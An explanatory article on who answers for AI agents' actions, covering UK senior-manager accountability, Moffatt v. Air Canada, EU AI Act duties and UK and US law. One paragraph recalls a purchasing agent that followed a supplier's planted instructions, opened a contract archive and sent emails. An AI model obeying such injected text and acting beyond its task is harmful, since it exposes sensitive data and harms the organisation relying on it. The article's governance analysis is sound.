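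Many security chiefs already fear such an outcome. The security company Trellix surveyed 600 of them, and Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026) reports that 92% felt their accountability for insider incidents had grown in the past year and 69% worried about their own liability. 63% lacked sufficient visibility into how employees use AI tools. Insider incidents include those caused by employees, so agents aren't the only reason for these worries. The survey also doesn't show how many security chiefs were punished for something they couldn't have prevented.

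Nandakumara proposes splitting the responsibility. The business leader who approved the agent's use should answer for the outcome, and the security chief should answer for the limits on its access and the means of stopping it. Each would then be responsible for something they can influence. For the £400 refund, the head of customer service would answer for letting an agent issue refunds at all, and the security chief for the missing limit.

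Elish's idea also fits ordinary employees better than it fits a chief information officer. She was writing about operators close to the machine, such as pilots, who had little say in its design. A chief information officer can demand better records or cancel a project. An employee whose login an agent uses can do neither, and the log will record the agent's actions as that employee's.

### What the UK's Senior Managers regime adds

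For years, UK financial regulation has made named individuals responsible for specific parts of a firm. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, each senior manager at a regulated firm has a written statement of the area they are responsible for. The FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) can act against a manager who fails to take reasonable steps to prevent breaches in that area, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains. A breach alone isn't enough to justify action against the manager, and the FCA's guidance emphasises "personal culpability", including whether the manager acted deliberately or fell below a reasonable standard.

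This is a serious answer to the crumple-zone objection, because the regime judges managers on what they could reasonably have done. A manager who lets an agent move customers' money without a usable log or a way to stop it may already have failed to take reasonable steps. The risk of punishment gives that manager a reason to demand those controls before launch. Finn, Stringer and Nakvi, in *Is agentic AI the greatest test of the SMCR so far*, add that the regime never required senior managers to do everything personally. They have always answered for work they delegated.

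The regime has no dedicated post for AI, and the FCA and PRA told Parliament they saw no need for one. Addleshaw Goddard expects attention to fall on the chief operations officer, who normally runs a firm's technology. But a manager in charge of insurance claims would also remain responsible for an agent that handles claims, and probably couldn't avoid that responsibility by blaming the IT department.

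Addleshaw Goddard also describes a case that the current rules don't clearly settle. A manager approves an AI tool after good test results, knowing that it will sometimes behave unexpectedly. The tool cuts waiting times from a month to two days, and 95% of customers get the same result as before. In the other 5% of cases, it fails badly and causes serious harm. The firm sees strong arguments that the manager isn't culpable, but thinks the question could still be argued either way. A human team might have made as many errors over the same period, but regulators have far more experience of judging how a manager should supervise people than AI tools.

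*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study commissioned by the FCA's board, concluded that the regime still applies to AI. No contributing firm wanted to change its model of accountability. But Mills expects responsibility to become harder to trace as people move from approving each action to watching agents work within set limits. CMS's *The Mills Review* notes that the meaning of "reasonable steps" is still unsettled.

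For now, responsibility may be easier to assign for most agents in UK finance. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 80% of the 105 firms that fully answered a Bank of England and FCA survey had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out. According to Mills, the existing arrangements work well while humans keep control in this way.

Parliament's Treasury Committee asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026, including what it expects of senior managers when AI causes harm. The FCA responded in October with examples of good and poor practice, including 20 case studies, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice* (2026). The examples create no new requirements. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) interprets the guidance to mean that a firm should be able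 to explain who oversees its AI models day to day and who is ultimately accountable for their use.

Gravitee's data don't show whether such a regime works. In financial services, 44% of respondents said accountability for agents was unclear, the highest share of any sector, but the release gives no separate figure for British respondents in that sector. If the sector had the same mix of countries as the whole sample, two-thirds of its respondents worked in the United States, where the UK regime doesn't apply.

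The regime raises a doubt about the finding that fewer than one in ten organisations have a named accountable person. If the six sectors were equal in size, about 50 respondents worked in British financial services, where nearly all regulated firms have senior managers who answer for their own areas, including any agents in them. If all 50 had answered yes, they would make up more than half of the survey's positive answers, which number fewer than 90. Many of them probably took the question to mean a person appointed specifically for agents. In that case, the low figure partly reflects how few organisations have created such a role, and some of those without one still have someone a regulator could hold responsible.

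### The organisation's liability to outsiders

Someone harmed by an agent doesn't usually need to know which employee was responsible. The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. Jake Moffatt's grandmother had died, and the airline's chatbot told him he could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the bereavement discount afterwards. Air Canada's policy didn't allow this, and the airline refused to pay him the discount.

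Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". It found the airline negligent and held it responsible for all the information on its website, whether from an ordinary page or a chatbot. Air Canada had to pay Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a chatbot that gave wrong information rather than an agent that took an action. But the reasoning would apply at least as strongly to an agent the company had authorised to make payments. The tribunal reached its decision without finding out why the chatbot gave a wrong answer or who at Air Canada should have checked it. Moffatt got his money, and the airline was left to settle any question of internal responsibility itself.

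Poor records can hurt the organisation. If a customer claims that the kettle shop's agent promised her £400, the shop needs a record of the conversation to prove that it didn't. It will also need the record to recover money from a supplier whose software caused the mistake. Nandakumara says the vendor "is never the answer" when someone asks who is accountable. That is good advice for a company facing an angry customer, but it overstates the law, since a supplier may owe the company compensation under their contract.

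### Does the law already cover agents?

The share of Gravitee's respondents who believed current regulation covers the risks of agents fell from 40% to 26% between April and October 2026. Whether regulation does cover those risks depends on what "covers" means. General laws on contracts, negligence and personal data already apply to an organisation that uses an agent, but few of them prescribe the controls Gravitee asked about, such as separate identities or a fast way to revoke access.

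The European Union's AI Act comes closest. It doesn't define AI agents, but the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act* explains that the Act's definitions of AI systems and models are broad enough to include them. The strictest duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, and the EU postponed those duties in an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates.

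| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Banned practices, such as harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 December 2027, originally 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028, originally 2 August 2027 |

From those later dates, the European Commission's *Article 26* will require an organisation that uses a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The organisation must also monitor the system, suspend it if it may present a serious enough risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Gravitee's question covered only 30 days, and seven out of eight organisations couldn't manage that. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns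 that an organisational chart won't be enough to prove oversight. An organisation needs a named reviewer with the power to decide, a clear trigger for stepping in, and a record of what happens when the system goes wrong.

These duties have two large gaps for agents. First, they cover only high-risk systems, so they would apply to a bank's agent that assesses whether people can repay a loan, but probably not to the kettle shop's refund agent. Second, an organisation only has to keep logs under its control, so its record can stop where another company's agent takes over part of the work. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), a study of how the EU's rules apply to companies that supply agents, lists transparency across such chains of work as a challenge specific to agents.

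Other European rules cover part of this gap. Adam Leon Smith, in a newsletter with the same title as that study, says a revised directive makes producers strictly liable for defective AI systems from late 2026, so an injured person doesn't have to prove negligence. Smith also describes guidance from Spain's data-protection authority, which recommends that no agent simultaneously read untrusted input, have access to sensitive data and take actions affecting people without human oversight. The purchasing agent that read a supplier's planted instructions, opened the contract archive and sent emails would have gone against this guidance.

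The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its data-protection law applies whenever an agent handles personal data, and makes the organisation that decides how to use the data responsible for keeping it secure. If an agent sends a customer's address to a stranger, the organisation has 72 hours to notify the Information Commissioner's Office, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gave organisations more freedom to make important decisions about people entirely by machine, but they must tell people about such decisions and let them ask for a human to step in.

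Some organisations also have to appoint a data protection officer to advise and monitor, but the organisation remains liable. Unlike a senior manager under the Senior Managers regime, the officer is not held personally responsible for the organisation's failures.

According to *AI In Financial Services*, the FCA has confirmed that its rules on how UK financial firms report major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near-misses. These reports could provide better data than any vendor survey, at least for one sector. In November the financial regulators also began a joint consultation on cyber guidance, which will influence how supervisors judge whether a senior manager took reasonable steps. A&O Shearman's *Proposed Financial Services Cyber And AI Guidance* (2026) points out that revoking a service account during an attack can interrupt an important service and lead to regulatory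 trouble. A manager could therefore have to justify cutting off an agent as well as leaving it running.

At the same time, the UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime Consultation Response* sets out a shared aim with the regulators to halve the regime's burden while keeping individual accountability "robust".

The United States has no general federal law on AI agents, but older laws cover some of what they do. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract formed by an "electronic agent" can be valid if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. The act does not specify when an agent's mistake binds its owner.

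Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This is essentially the argument that failed for Air Canada. Defendants can still argue that the system didn't cause the harm, or that someone else was at fault.

American hospitals have had specific duties for much longer. The federal security rule for electronic health records requires them to name a security official, give each user a unique identifier and record activity in systems that hold patient data. It defines a user as a "person or entity" with authorised access, so it is debatable whether an agent counts as a user.
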